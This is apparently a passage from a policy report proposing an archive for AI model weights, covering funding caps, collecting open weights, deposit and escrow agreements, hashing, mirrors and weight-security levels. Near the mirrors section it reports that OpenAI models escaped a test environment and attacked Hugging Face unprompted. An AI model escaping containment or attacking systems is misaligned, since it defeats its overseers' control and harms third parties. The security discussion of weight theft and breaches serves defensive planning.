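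Seventy million euros is a lot for an archive, but it is less than 1% of what Nvidia has agreed to pay for Hugging Face. At the same 3% return, Software Heritage would need an endowment of between €67 million and €100 million to cover its estimated annual costs. The €20 million to €40 million that Di Cosmo has asked for would earn only €600,000 to €1.2 million a year, so the archive would still depend on yearly contributions.

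### When the sponsors make the models

Companies have sponsored Software Heritage without any obvious harm. The most interesting sponsor is Microsoft, because it owns GitHub and the archive exists partly to protect people from the loss of sites like GitHub. Di Cosmo published a book attacking Microsoft in 1998, and he told Pépin that the company had once been his number one enemy but had changed radically. Sponsorship hasn't stopped him from warning about GitHub. In his talk to the Commission, he showed a chart headed "A clear and present danger", which gave GitHub a 78.5% share of the platforms that europa.eu developers use.

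That is reassuring, but it depended on Di Cosmo's character and on how little was at stake for Microsoft. The archive holds copies of code that Microsoft can already see, and no evidence that Microsoft would want removed. A company that sponsored a model archive could have three other interests at once. As a depositor, it would want easy terms for withdrawing or hiding its models. It would also compete with other depositors, and might want to know what they had deposited. If one of its models harmed somebody, the archive's copy could become evidence against it.

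The cloud company that wants the archive to delete a model during a lawsuit pays 30% of the archive's budget. Its share of the €2.1 million is €630,000, enough to pay for six of the twelve staff. Even without a threat from the company, employees know who funds their salaries, and may answer the family's lawyers a little more slowly than they would if the company weren't a funder. Board rules can keep the company's director out of the meeting, but they can't remove this pressure on the staff.

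Sponsorship can also cause trouble even when no sponsor tries to influence the archive. An American developer's lawyers might refuse to deposit weights in an archive that Huawei helps to fund, and a Chinese developer might feel the same about Microsoft. Software Heritage can take money from both companies because it holds nothing confidential from either. A model archive that wants closed models from both countries may have to turn down some sponsors who have done nothing wrong.

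### Five ways to limit the conflict

**A cap on each sponsor** is the easiest rule to write. If no company may pay more than 10% of the budget, none can withdraw more than €210,000, enough to pay about two employees. As with board seats, companies with the same owner should count as one. The archive should also count gifts in kind at their market price, since a chipmaker could otherwise stay within the cash limit and still donate €9 million worth of machines.

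A strict cap on each funder's share would make a new archive hard to start. Inria supplied nearly half of Software Heritage's budget three years after the work began, and the archive would not exist without that money. A new archive could let one public or charitable funder pay half at first, then lower the limit to 10% over five years. It should apply the 10% limit to AI developers from the first day. Because a cap on each funder does not limit the influence of several companies acting together, the archive also needs a limit on their combined share, perhaps a quarter.

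**A levy on each deposited model** would make developers pay in proportion to their use of the archive. An equal share of the budget would be €10,500 per model each year. Anthropic would pay €84,000 a year for the eight models it retired in 2026, which it could easily afford. But the archive could charge only for closed models, because it would copy most open ones from public sites, and their developers would have no reason to pay for copies they hadn't requested. If 40 of the 200 models were closed, the levy would raise €420,000, a fifth of the budget.

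Because depositing is voluntary, a yearly levy would also give developers a reason to deposit fewer models, and the ones they leave out may be those that investigators would most like to see. The payments would stop if a developer went bankrupt, which is when its deposit matters most. The archive couldn't respond to missed payments by deleting the model, because that would defeat the archive's purpose and might be just what the developer wanted.

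**Prepaid deposits** avoid most of these problems. The developer pays once, when it hands over the model, and the archive invests the money. The price for a full share of the costs would be €350,000 per model, or €2.8 million for Anthropic's eight models. The developer can't withhold money it has already paid, so the archive keeps its income from the deposit even if the developer closes, changes owners or ends up in court. The archive should not refund the deposit even if the outside panel later approves destroying the model, so that no developer gains financially from a deletion.

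Prepayment is risky because the archive has to estimate its costs correctly for decades and can't ask developers for more money later. The archive also faces most of its costs from the start, when it has received few deposits. Ten prepaid models would bring in €3.5 million, but that sum would earn only €105,000 a year. And a developer may refuse to pay €350,000 for a service that mainly benefits other people. The archive should accept €10,000, the cost of the disks, if it would otherwise not get the model. To prevent favouritism, it would have to publish the conditions for the lower price and offer them to everyone.

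Public funding avoids commercial conflicts of interest but creates political ones. Software Heritage shows that money from many public bodies can still come from one state. An archive of AI models should therefore limit the total funding from any one country, including grants to universities. It would be better funded by two or three governments that slightly distrust each other than by one enthusiastic government.

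A common fund could partly separate those who pay from those who decide. GitHub's *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund* proposes that industry, national governments and the EU pay into a single fund for the upkeep of open-source software. GitHub's main reason is that overworked maintainers shouldn't have to apply to dozens of funds with different rules. For a model archive, the greater benefit would be that no company could stop funding the archive without leaving the whole fund. This works only if the companies don't choose which projects receive the money.

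**An endowment** gives the best protection but is the hardest funding to obtain. A rich donor may insist on conditions before giving the money, but can't threaten to stop paying afterwards. Even a partial endowment of €20 million would earn €600,000 a year, enough to cover the whole security budget. If the archive invested in an ordinary stock index fund, however, it would hold shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, and would profit from the success of companies whose models it might have to help investigate. It could exclude AI developers from its investments and accept a slightly less diversified portfolio.

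No single funding method is enough at the start. The table shows one combination that would pay for an established archive that stores models without running them.

| Source | Assumption | Yearly income |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment | €20 million at 3% | €600,000 |
| Prepaid deposits | 40 closed models at €350,000 each, invested at 3% | €420,000 |
| Governments | Three countries at €200,000 each | €600,000 |
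| Company sponsors | Four at €120,000 each | €480,000 |
| **Total** | | **€2,100,000** |

Each company would supply less than 6% of the budget, and all four together less than a quarter. If the cloud company left after a dispute, the archive would lose about one job. Sponsors should pay for three years in advance, as Software Heritage's library members already can, so that the archive has time to replace any sponsor that leaves. A reserve of one year's spending would help if several left together.

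Running models would cost another €2.45 million a year, and the archive shouldn't promise to do it until it has separate funding. Short grants are poorly suited to upkeep, but they would be useful here because a study of an old model lasts only a limited time. A research funder could pay for the machine time, and the archive could switch the machine off when the money ran out without losing the model.

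## Obtaining the weights

Software Heritage collects nearly all of its code without asking the people who wrote it, because they have already published it where anyone can copy it. The same method would work for most open-weight models, though access and licences would cause some trouble. It wouldn't work for closed weights, because developers never put them on a public site. An archive can get those only if the developer agrees or a government compels the developer to provide them.

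### How Software Heritage collects code

Software Heritage's staff maintain a list of sites that host code. For each type of site, a small program called a lister finds the address of every project. GitHub needs its own lister, but the one for GitLab works on any site that runs GitLab's software, as Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli explained. By May 2026 the archive had copied projects from more than 5,000 hosting platforms, according to *Art in Humanity's Code* (2026).

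A scheduler sets the wait between visits to each project. In the founders' design, it halves the wait if the project has changed since the last visit and doubles it if it hasn't, within limits of 12 hours and 64 days. About 90% of the projects on large sites soon reach the 64-day limit, which frees capacity for active ones.

Programs called loaders then copy the code. Each loader handles one format, such as Git, the most widely used system for recording changes to code. The loader takes a project's whole history but adds only the parts the archive lacks. The first copy of Linux brought in more than 600,000 recorded changes. GitHub has thousands of slightly different copies of Linux, and each adds only the few changes that are new.

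Zacchiroli was still presenting the same design in a talk in February 2026, but the archive has trouble keeping up. In early 2025 Software Heritage was one to two years behind because it lacked resources, though it planned to cut the delay to days or weeks. With a delay of a year or more, a developer may delete a six-month-old project before any loader copies it.

Anyone who doesn't want to wait can use Save Code Now, a web form that takes the address of a single project. If Software Heritage knows the site, it copies the project as soon as possible. If not, a person reviews the request first, which can take a few days. Add Forge Now does the same for a whole hosting site, and had brought in more than 200 sites by the time of Software Heritage's *Annual Report 2023* (2024).

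Software Heritage receives some code through partners. Researchers can submit theirs through HAL, France's national open-access archive, which passes it on with a description. The Open Invention Network (2026), which protects open-source software from patent claims, lists more than 5,100 software packages covered by its agreement. It worked with Software Heritage to archive the code for every package it could, and its list now links to the archived copies.

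Software Heritage worked with UNESCO and the University of Pisa to develop a separate process for acquiring historic software. Volunteers track down the code of important old programs and talk to their creators while that is still possible. Some of these programs were never online, so somebody has to find the owner and ask for the code. This is the closest Software Heritage comes to the problem of closed weights, and it handles such programs one at a time.

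### What GitHub agreed to in 2019

Software Heritage had been copying projects from GitHub for years before the two organisations made an agreement, which they announced in 2019. Di Cosmo presented the archive at GitHub's conference that year (*Software Heritage at GitHub Universe*, 2019). According to Software Heritage's *GitHub joins forces to preserve source code*, GitHub promised help with the process for historic software and support from its engineers to make the copying more efficient.

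GitHub's *Persistence of public repositories* explains that its archive programme includes all public projects by default and that partners copy them through the same public interface other programs use. GitHub therefore did not need to grant access to anything secret. Copying was already legal and technically possible, and the agreement made it easier. This was useful because GitHub already hosted more than 55 million projects in early 2017 and could have slowed the archive's programs whenever they caused problems.

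Software Heritage can work this way because French law lets it copy first and deal with objections afterwards. According to its *Archive content policy*, it isn't liable for copyright infringement if it gives rights holders a workable way to request removal. Software Heritage advises people who don't want their code archived to make it private. Developers of closed models already keep their weights private, so an archive can't simply copy them.

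### Why Software Heritage doesn't hold the weights already

Software Heritage does not archive files larger than 100 megabytes, which it considers unlikely to be source code and too heavy for its systems. At two bytes per weight, 100 megabytes holds 50 million weights, so a trillion-weight model is 20,000 times the limit. Software Heritage may well hold some tiny models already, because it keeps the binaries it happens to find inside a project.

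Software Heritage already had this limit in 2017, when its developers found 54,803 files that exceeded it, some of them images of whole DVDs. The files had been inherited from an earlier archive. These few files took up perhaps 5–10% of all the storage and slowed the system down, so the developers moved them elsewhere. They recorded this in *move contents larger than current injection limit to separate object storage*.

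A model archive could reuse the loaders and raise the limit, which is a setting, but it would also have to rewrite part of the code. The version in Software Heritage's *Source code for swh.loader.core.converters* reads each whole file into memory before storing it. This works for a small JavaScript file, but a 200-gigabyte file of weights would need 200 gigabytes of memory.

Software Heritage would also need a lister for model sites. It has 31 listers, some unfinished, and none covers Hugging Face or any similar site. A user could probably still submit a model's address by hand through Save Code Now, since Hugging Face keeps models in Git. But Hugging Face stores the weights separately and leaves a pointer in their place, a short text file with the real file's size and fingerprint. A loader that copied only the Git project would save the documentation and the pointer but not the weights,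 and one that also downloaded the weights would run into the size limit.

The pointers contain the fingerprints that a model archive needs for its list of published models. A founder could copy the pointers and documentation for all 3 million models within weeks, well before Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face.

### Crawling for open-weight models

Hugging Face is the obvious place to begin. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) names four other widely used sites: Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub and PyTorch Hub. A crawler should also cover ModelScope, a Chinese site run by Alibaba, and the developers' own download pages. The crawler must copy the files without opening them. PyTorch Hub's standard loading function, for example, runs whatever code comes with the model, so a malicious upload could take over the archive's machine.

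Hugging Face's published download limits would cause little trouble. In September 2025, a free account could make 1,000 searches or similar requests every five minutes, plus 5,000 requests for files, according to Hugging Face's *Hub Rate limits*. At one request per model, listing 3 million models would take about ten days. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, the archive could download 200 models of 2 terabytes each in four days. At the same speed, a full copy of 30 petabytes would take nine months, and it would leave Hugging Face with a large bill for traffic. For a copy that large, the archive should ask Hugging Face for the kind of help that GitHub gave Software Heritage.

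The scheduler would need different rules. Earlier research summarised in *When Models Meet Users* (2026) found that published weights seldom change and that maintainers mostly update the documentation and settings. After making the first copy, the crawler can therefore check the small pointer file and download the weights again only if the fingerprint is new.

The archive has to make its first copy quickly, though, because an owner can permanently delete a weights file or a project's whole history, as Hugging Face's *Storage limits* warns. The site also asks users to make large uploads as useful to the community as possible, as shown by likes or downloads, and expects heavy users to pay. That gives the owner of an unpopular model a reason to delete it. With a delay of one to two years, like Software Heritage's in early 2025, the archive would lose many of the obscure models that most need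 it.

Some developers require people to fill in a form before downloading their open-weight models. Meta asks people who want its Llama models to give their details and accept a licence, then reviews each application, which can take a few days, according to *Hugging Face*, Meta's guide to downloading them. Model owners can approve only individuals, not organisations, according to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, so the archive's access would belong to one of its employees. Owners can withdraw access at any time, and anyone they reject can't apply again, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. The archive should write to the developers for permission to keep and share everything they publish, rather than use a program to fill in the forms. Few developers of important models use such forms, so the archive would not have to write many letters.

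### Licences for open weights

Licensing is more complicated than access. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counts 162 types of licence on Hugging Face. The easiest for an archive is Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone copy and share the files. Google released the weights of Gemma 2 under its own terms. For the later Gemma 4, and for Alibaba's Qwen3.5, *One Offset, Many Models* (2026) lists the licence as Apache 2.0.

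Many other models come with rules about what people may do with them. In the sample studied by *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 17.8% had a custom licence with such rules, and another 3.4% were Gemma models with a separate use policy. An archive can usually comply by sending the licence along with the weights. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes, for example, that anyone who passes on a model derived from Llama 3.1 has to follow Meta's requirements on naming, credit and acceptable use.

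Models with a revocable licence or no stated licence need more care. Meta's Llama licence is explicitly revocable, according to *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025), so Meta might tell the archive to stop sharing a model. The archive should ask Meta for a permanent right to preserve the files before any dispute arises. An older study of 159,000 models on Hugging Face, cited in *When Models Meet Users*, found that only 32% specified a licence. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers weights, since no person wrote the numbers. The cautious course is to store models with no stated licence but offer them for download only after the owner has agreed.

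The licence label on a model can also be wrong. People who fine-tune a model often release their version under a more permissive licence than the original, even when the original licence requires them to pass on its terms. The archive should record the label as the uploader's claim and list the parent model's licence beside it.

### What a developer gains from depositing a closed model

For a closed model such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, the archive has to persuade the developer to provide the weights, and the developer will want to know what it gets in return.

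Credibility is probably the biggest gain. Anthropic has promised to keep its weights, but outsiders have to trust it to do so. If a custodian held a copy and confirmed every year that it was intact, the promise would no longer depend on that trust. A developer that fears lawsuits might also want the custodian as a witness, because the developer could then show a court that it had handed over the model before anyone complained, and so could not have altered the file afterwards.

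A deposit also provides continuity for business customers if the developer fails. A hospital that has spent a year testing a system built on one model would be more willing to sign a contract if the model could remain available after its developer closed. This would help small developers more than large ones, because customers worry less about a large developer closing.

Researchers would have a reason to prefer models that they can return to. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) used fifteen models through an online service between 30 May and 11 June 2026. When the models were checked again on 17 August, ten were gone, and the first had disappeared five days after the measurements ended. A developer whose models remained available would have a stronger case for scientists to test and cite them.

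The developer would save very little money by depositing the weights. Keeping a 2-terabyte file in ordinary cloud storage costs about €480 a year, while a fully funded deposit would cost €350,000. The saving would be larger if the archive also ran the model for researchers, because the developer could then stop keeping old systems compatible for them.

### What the developer risks

Developers will raise the risk of theft first, since a second copy gives thieves another place to steal the model from. Their lawyers may worry more about subpoenas, which are orders to hand over evidence. A court can already order the developer to produce its own copy, but a deposit leaves the developer with less control, because the archive has less reason to fight a broad demand and the developer can no longer end the matter by deleting the model. That benefits the public, but the developer's lawyers probably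 won't see it as an advantage.

The archive could also be sued. An author who believes that a model memorised their novel might sue everyone who holds a copy of the model and ask the court to order the weights destroyed.

A developer can normally give its weights to a custodian under a strict confidentiality agreement without losing trade secret protection. US and EU law both protect a trade secret as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and developers already let cloud companies hold their weights. The protection would be in doubt if the archive were careless and the developer knew it, so the developer will want the right to inspect the archive's security.

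The combined gains are modest and the worst possible loss is large, so a developer in a strong position could reasonably decline to deposit its current models. For a model it retired a year ago, the possible loss is much smaller and the gain in credibility is about the same.

### What software escrow can teach

Businesses have long had a similar problem with ordinary software. A bank that depends on a small vendor's program usually has only the executable, so it can't repair the program if the vendor closes. In a software escrow, the vendor gives the source code to a third company, the escrow agent. The agent must give the code to the bank if the vendor goes bankrupt, stops maintaining the program or triggers another release condition in the contract. When the bank requests the code, the agent normally tells the vendor before releasing it. If the vendor objects, the agent keeps the code until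 an arbitrator or a court decides.

Escrow deposits tend to fail because the vendor forgets a password or a third-party component, or deposits version 3 and sends nothing more when the customer moves to version 5. Escrow agents therefore offer tests, from checking that the files open to building the whole program and comparing it with the one the customer uses. A customer that pays only for the file check may not discover what is missing until the vendor's engineers have gone.

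There seem to be no independent figures on how often deposits fail these tests or how often vendors block a release. Escrow agents know the most, but they sell the tests, so they have a reason to make failure look common. A founder should ask two or three agents for their records before choosing a procedure.

An archive can copy the basic escrow arrangement with three changes. The bank in an escrow agreement can sue if the agent does nothing, but the historians and families who might need an old model have signed no contract. The agreement should therefore name somebody who can enforce it for them, such as a university library. An ordinary escrow also ends when the customer stops paying, and the agent then returns or destroys the code. An archive's agreement must rule this out. Finally, the bank keeps the source code secret once it receives it, whereas published weights would be permanently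 available to everybody, so "release" in a model deposit should at first mean supervised research.

### A sample deposit agreement

The terms below are for one closed model. The periods and sums are starting points for negotiation.

| Question | Sample term |
|---|---|
| What does the developer provide when it launches the model? | Fingerprints of the weights files within seven days, and every system prompt with its dates |
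| What does it provide at retirement? | The weights in their most precise form, the code that runs them, the tokenizer and the documentation, all before the model goes offline. Safety filters follow once no current product uses them. |
| Who checks that the model runs? | An independent tester whom both sides accept, working on the developer's machines |
| When may researchers use it? | Ten years after retirement. Earlier if the developer agrees, closes without a successor, or no longer has a working copy of its own. |
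| Who settles disputes? | An arbitrator, within 90 days. The weights stay sealed until then. |
| What happens in a bankruptcy? | The archive keeps its copy and its rights. Anyone who buys the model takes over the developer's duties. |
| What happens in a merger? | The new owner is bound by the agreement and confirms this in writing within 30 days. It can't withdraw the model. |
| What if a court demands the weights? | The archive tells the developer within two working days, if the law allows, and asks the court to keep them confidential. |
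| Who pays if the weights leak? | The archive, up to €5 million, which its insurance covers. The limit doesn't apply if its managers leaked them on purpose. |
| Who pays for claims about training data? | The developer |
| Who can enforce the agreement? | The developer, the archive and a named university library |

Suppose a developer announces on 1 March 2027 that it will retire a model on 30 April. It gave the archive the model's fingerprints at launch, so the archive can detect a substituted file. If the archive is abroad, the developer also applies for any export permit it needs.

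In March, while the model is still on sale, the tester asks it 200 short questions through the public service, 50 times each, and records how often each answer comes up. In mid-April the tester visits the developer, checks the fingerprints of the files due for deposit, loads them on the developer's machines and asks the same questions. The answers won't match word for word, because models generate text partly at random, but the frequencies should be close. If they aren't, the most likely cause is a missing filter or setting, and the developer's engineers are there to find it. The tester then checks that the files on the archive's disks have the same fingerprints. Because this test runs on the developer's machines, the archive doesn't have to buy a €3 million machine to find out whether the deposit works.

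In 2029 a larger company buys the developer. The buyer wants the old model back because it plans to sell something similar. Under the agreement it can have a copy, but the archive keeps its own. The purchase doesn't open the model to researchers, since the buyer is a successor and still has the weights. Unlike Anthropic's pledge, the agreement specifies in advance what happens after a merger.

In 2032 the buyer goes bankrupt. American law often prevents a contract from taking something away from a company just because it has filed for bankruptcy, so a clause that released the weights on the day of the filing might not hold up. However, Section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a licensee of intellectual property keep using it even if the bankrupt owner drops the contract, and it also covers related agreements such as an escrow. The archive should therefore receive a licence on the day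 of the deposit, allowing it to store the model at once and to let researchers use it later. A promise to grant a licence after a bankruptcy would be much weaker. Rules differ by country, so a bankruptcy lawyer in the developer's country should check this clause before anyone signs.

If another company buys the model out of the bankruptcy and keeps a working copy, the weights stay sealed until 2037. If nobody does, the archive announces that it plans to open the model to researchers, and anyone with a claim has 30 days to object. A creditor might argue that the weights are still worth something. The arbitrator would then have to decide whether a working copy exists outside the archive, a factual question that a tester can answer in a day.

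The fixed date is the most valuable term in the agreement because it is easy to verify, whereas people can argue for years about whether a company has really closed. If developers find ten years too short, the archive could accept fifteen or twenty. It could also let its outside panel delay the opening of a model that is still dangerous, but it shouldn't accept a deposit with no date.

The limit on liability will also be hard to negotiate. A frontier model may have cost hundreds of millions to train, and an archive with a budget of €2.1 million can't insure it for that. The developer has to accept that it could never recover the full value, which is easier for a model that no longer earns anything. The limit also binds only the archive and the developer, so if criminals stole the weights and used them to attack a hospital, the hospital could still sue both.

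A developer that won't hand over the full model might deposit a small imitation of it. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments make developers publish models with 0.5% to 5% as many weights as their frontier models, trained on the same data and taught to copy them. It estimates the cost at about $93,000 for a model with 8 billion weights. Such a model would help researchers who study how AI works inside, but it would be of little use to a family trying to prove what a chatbot told a relative, because the small model might have answered differently.

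If no developer volunteers, the alternative is a law that makes deposit compulsory, as many countries have for printed books.

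## Keeping copies safe and proving they are intact

An archive's staff have to keep every number in a model file unchanged for decades and be able to prove that they have. Software Heritage does this for source code by giving each file an identifier computed from its contents and by helping other institutions run full copies of the archive. With small changes, both methods suit open-weight models. Closed models are harder to protect because each extra copy increases the risk of theft.

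### How Software Heritage names and stores a file

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. The fingerprints a developer would send an archive when launching a model are hashes, and so is the main part of a SWHID. For example, a file containing only the words "hello world" and a line break has the SWHID swh:1:cnt:3b18e512dba79e4c8300dd08aeb37f8e728b8dad. Anyone who makes the same file and computes its SWHID gets the same forty characters after the last colon.

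The letters "cnt" stand for the content of a file. Directories, commits, releases and snapshots of whole projects have their own types of SWHID. No central body issues these identifiers. Nesbitt points out that they are the same hashes Git uses, so any project copied with Git already contains valid SWHIDs, even if Software Heritage has never archived it.

The archive calculates a directory's hash from the names and hashes of the files in it, and a commit's hash from its directory, the previous commit and the programmer's note. This arrangement, in which each hash depends on the ones below it, is called a Merkle graph. Suppose a weather app and a chess game both contain a file called dates.js:

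1. Software Heritage copies the app first. It stores dates.js and weather.js, then a directory that lists both hashes, then the commit.
2. When it reaches the game, it hashes dates.js and finds that it already has a file with that hash. It stores only chess.js and a new directory that lists chess.js and the existing dates.js. The archive now holds three files instead of four.
3. The game's programmer corrects a typing error in dates.js. The corrected file has a new hash, so the game's directory and commit get new hashes too. The old file stays, because the weather app still refers to it.

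Anyone who downloads the game can recalculate the hashes, from the files up to the commit. If a single character in any file has changed, the commit's hash won't match. A scientist can therefore print one SWHID in a paper, and readers can use it to check thousands of files without having to trust whoever gave them the copy.

Outsiders can also use hashes to find gaps in the archive. In September 2026 Nesbitt checked about 7,000 projects behind the most widely used software packages. Software Heritage had the current version of 71.3% of them, and an older version of nearly all the rest. For 46 projects he found nothing at any address he tried, so he calculated hashes from the published packages, searched for those instead, and found that the archive had content from all 46. A model archive should let people check its collection by hashing a model they have downloaded and looking up the hash.

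### What has to change for weights

SWHIDs rely on SHA-1, a hash function from 1995 that is no longer safe against deliberate attack. In 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. This kind of attack requires someone to prepare both files in advance. Nobody has found a practical way to forge a match for a file that already exists, so code that honest people archived years ago is not in danger.

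A depositor would be well placed to prepare two versions of a model with the same SHA-1 hash, one that gives dangerous advice and one that doesn't, and later show a court whichever version helped its case. The fraud would be elaborate, and software can detect the known methods of producing matching hashes, but an archive that wants to provide evidence should rule it out.

The archive could avoid SHA-1's weakness by using SHA-256, a stronger function for which no one has found two different files with the same hash. Its identifiers would have 64 characters instead of 40, and they would no longer match the hashes Git uses by default or count as SWHIDs under the current standard. These drawbacks are small. The pointer files on Hugging Face already contain SHA-256 hashes, which the archive could copy, and it could still use SWHIDs for the code and documentation that come with a model.

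Hashing a 2-terabyte model takes over half an hour at a gigabyte per second, and a mismatch shows that the file is damaged but not where. The archive should also divide each weights file into small blocks, hash every block and combine the hashes into a tree, so that staff can find a damaged block and replace it from another copy.

Storing duplicate data only once saves little space with fine-tuned models, because most of their weights have changed. A 2-terabyte model with ten fully fine-tuned variants takes up 22 terabytes. The saving is large only when people re-upload an unchanged model, or when a team trains an adapter, a small add-on file that leaves the original weights as they were. The same model with ten 10-gigabyte adapters would take up 2.1 terabytes.

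The graph is still worth adopting for its links. If each variant's entry includes its parent's hash, a researcher can trace a model back to the exact file its makers started from, provided the makers named the right parent.

### The mirror programme

Software Heritage expects its mirrors to give "much higher resilience" than more copies of its own would. A single mistaken command, bankruptcy or court order could destroy all the copies it holds itself.

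Two mirrors are running. ENEA, Italy's national agency for new technologies and energy, announced the first in an October 2019 statement on Software Heritage's *Mirrors* page and opened it to the public on 13 December 2023. GRNET, a Greek state company that runs networks for universities, followed in 2025. The University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany announced in Software Heritage's *University of Duisburg-Essen* (2026) that it is preparing a third with money from the state of North Rhine-Westphalia.

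Software Heritage (2025) reported that GRNET took 12 months to copy more than 20 billion files to its Greek mirror of the archive. GRNET has 1.5 petabytes of storage for the mirror's search and user services. Its agreement with Inria guarantees support for the mirror for three years, from May 2025 to 2028, although the archive is meant to last for centuries. GRNET is paying for the work itself while it looks for other funds.

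Before an institution can start a mirror, it must promise Software Heritage four things:

- It will respect an ethical charter for mirrors and adopt one of its own in the same spirit.
- Its terms of use, for single requests and for bulk downloads, will be in line with Software Heritage's.
- It will treat the contents, and especially personal data, in line with Software Heritage's content policy.
- It will run the mirror properly for at least three years.

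Software Heritage's *Ethical Charter for Mirrors* requires mirror operators to keep restrictions that protect people's data, even if local law doesn't require them. Operators must also ask researchers who want the full dataset not to pass it on, offer access without discrimination, and share their improvements to the software. In return, operators may have a say in how Software Heritage is run.

A mirror doesn't have to copy every deletion. When Software Heritage removes something, its software can notify the mirrors and hide their copies until each operator decides what to do. A French order to remove a file therefore doesn't automatically destroy the Italian copy. But all three hosts, like Inria, are public bodies in the European Union, so a single EU law could apply to every copy. A mirror in Canada or Japan would add more protection than a fourth one in Europe.

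### Mirrors for open-weight models

Open-weight models would be easier to mirror than source code. GRNET needed a year because it had to copy billions of tiny files and rebuild the links between them. Mirroring the 200 large models in the sample budget would mean copying far fewer files, and the disks would cost €40,000, which many universities could afford.

Theft hardly matters for models that are already public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has more than three million downloads a month, so one more public copy gives a criminal almost nothing. Another copy could matter if the model is obscure and its developer has withdrawn it as dangerous, so the archive needs to send its mirrors removal notices, as Software Heritage does.

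Mirrors would also help after a break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, because an altered weights file would no longer match the mirror's hash. The OpenAI models responsible had escaped from a test environment, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

### How many copies of a closed model?

Suppose that, over twenty years, each site has a 10% chance of losing its copy of a closed model and a 5% chance of letting a thief copy it. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that what happens at one site doesn't affect the others. With *n* sites, the chance of losing every copy is 0.1^*n*, and the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95^*n*.

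| Sites | Chance of losing every copy | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 22.6% |

Keeping copies at three sites instead of one removes nearly all the risk of loss but almost triples the risk of theft. Going from three sites to five is not worthwhile for a secret model, because it lowers the risk of loss by only a tenth of a percentage point and raises the risk of theft by more than eight points.

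The best number of sites depends on how bad loss is compared with theft. If they are equally bad, two sites are best, with a 1% chance of loss and a 9.75% chance of theft. A historian who thinks loss is ten times worse would choose three sites, and a developer who thinks theft is ten times worse would choose one. Since the developer normally keeps its own copy, the archive may need only one or two more copies.

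The sites also have to be independent. If there is a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys all copies at once, such as a faulty update that every site installs, three sites have a 1.1% chance of losing everything and five have a 1.0% chance. Adding sites under the same management therefore does little for preservation, and it creates more opportunities for theft.

### What the current security standard demands

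The risk of theft depends on the site's security. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the American research institute RAND defined the usual five-level security scale in 2024. They started from 38 kinds of attack on model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hackers, and level 5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the best of them.

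RAND's levels now serve mainly as vocabulary. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, turned the highest level into detailed requirements. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose members include security engineers from the leading AI companies. Their preliminary draft, published in March 2026, is the closest thing to a current standard. It assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts who spend years on the job with a budget of up to $1 billion. Among other things, it requires:

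- a network with no connection to the outside world, and a separate zone within it for the weights
- windowless rooms with shielding against stray radio signals, and two sets of interlocking doors at every entrance
- a response to any alarm within 5 minutes, or 15 if staff lock the material in approved containers when they leave
- two authorised people in the room at all times, and approval by two people for any operation on the weights
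- hardware that limits how fast data can leave the zone.

Limiting how fast data can leave the hardware would slow a thief even if nobody noticed the theft. At one megabit per second, copying a 2-terabyte model would take about 185 days.

AI companies don't meet this standard yet, but the task force wants them to be able to by 2028 or 2029. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Their security has failed against much weaker opponents than a foreign state. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that a small Indian firm called Hacktron had broken into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model. In April, unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview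 through a contractor's access on the day of its limited release (*Closing the AI Security Gap*).

Money alone may not solve this. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) concluded that no company can handle state attackers alone. An essay published by IFP, an American think tank, proposes a national sprint to reach level 5. A non-profit with a dozen employees can't match that effort.

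However, an archive that only stores models can protect them more easily than an AI company can. The company's researchers and customers use its models all day, so the weights have to be on running machines that many people and programs can reach. An archive could keep the weights on disks in a safe that two people open twice a year. It wouldn't need secure AI chips or a fast internal network. Weights are also easier to guard than the know-how for building models, which is spread across documents and people's heads. A later RAND report notes that weights can be "centralized and secured".

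Guarding the building would still be expensive. Staffing a single guard post day and night takes about five people, or €250,000 a year if each costs €50,000. That is more than the €200,000 per site that the sample budget allows for security. A small archive should therefore rent a vault in a building that already has guards, such as a national archive or a central bank. The case of Anthropic's contractor shows why it should also check the people who deliver the disks and maintain the locks as carefully as it checks its own staff.

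Some models need more protection than others. Level 3 is probably enough for a retired model that open-weight models have caught up with. A model with an unmatched ability to find security flaws or design dangerous viruses would need level 4 or 5, which the archive can't provide.

### Splitting the key among several institutions

If the developer encrypts the weights before handing them over, a thief who steals the archive's disks can't read the weights without the key. Whoever holds the key then becomes the target, so no single person or institution should hold all of it.

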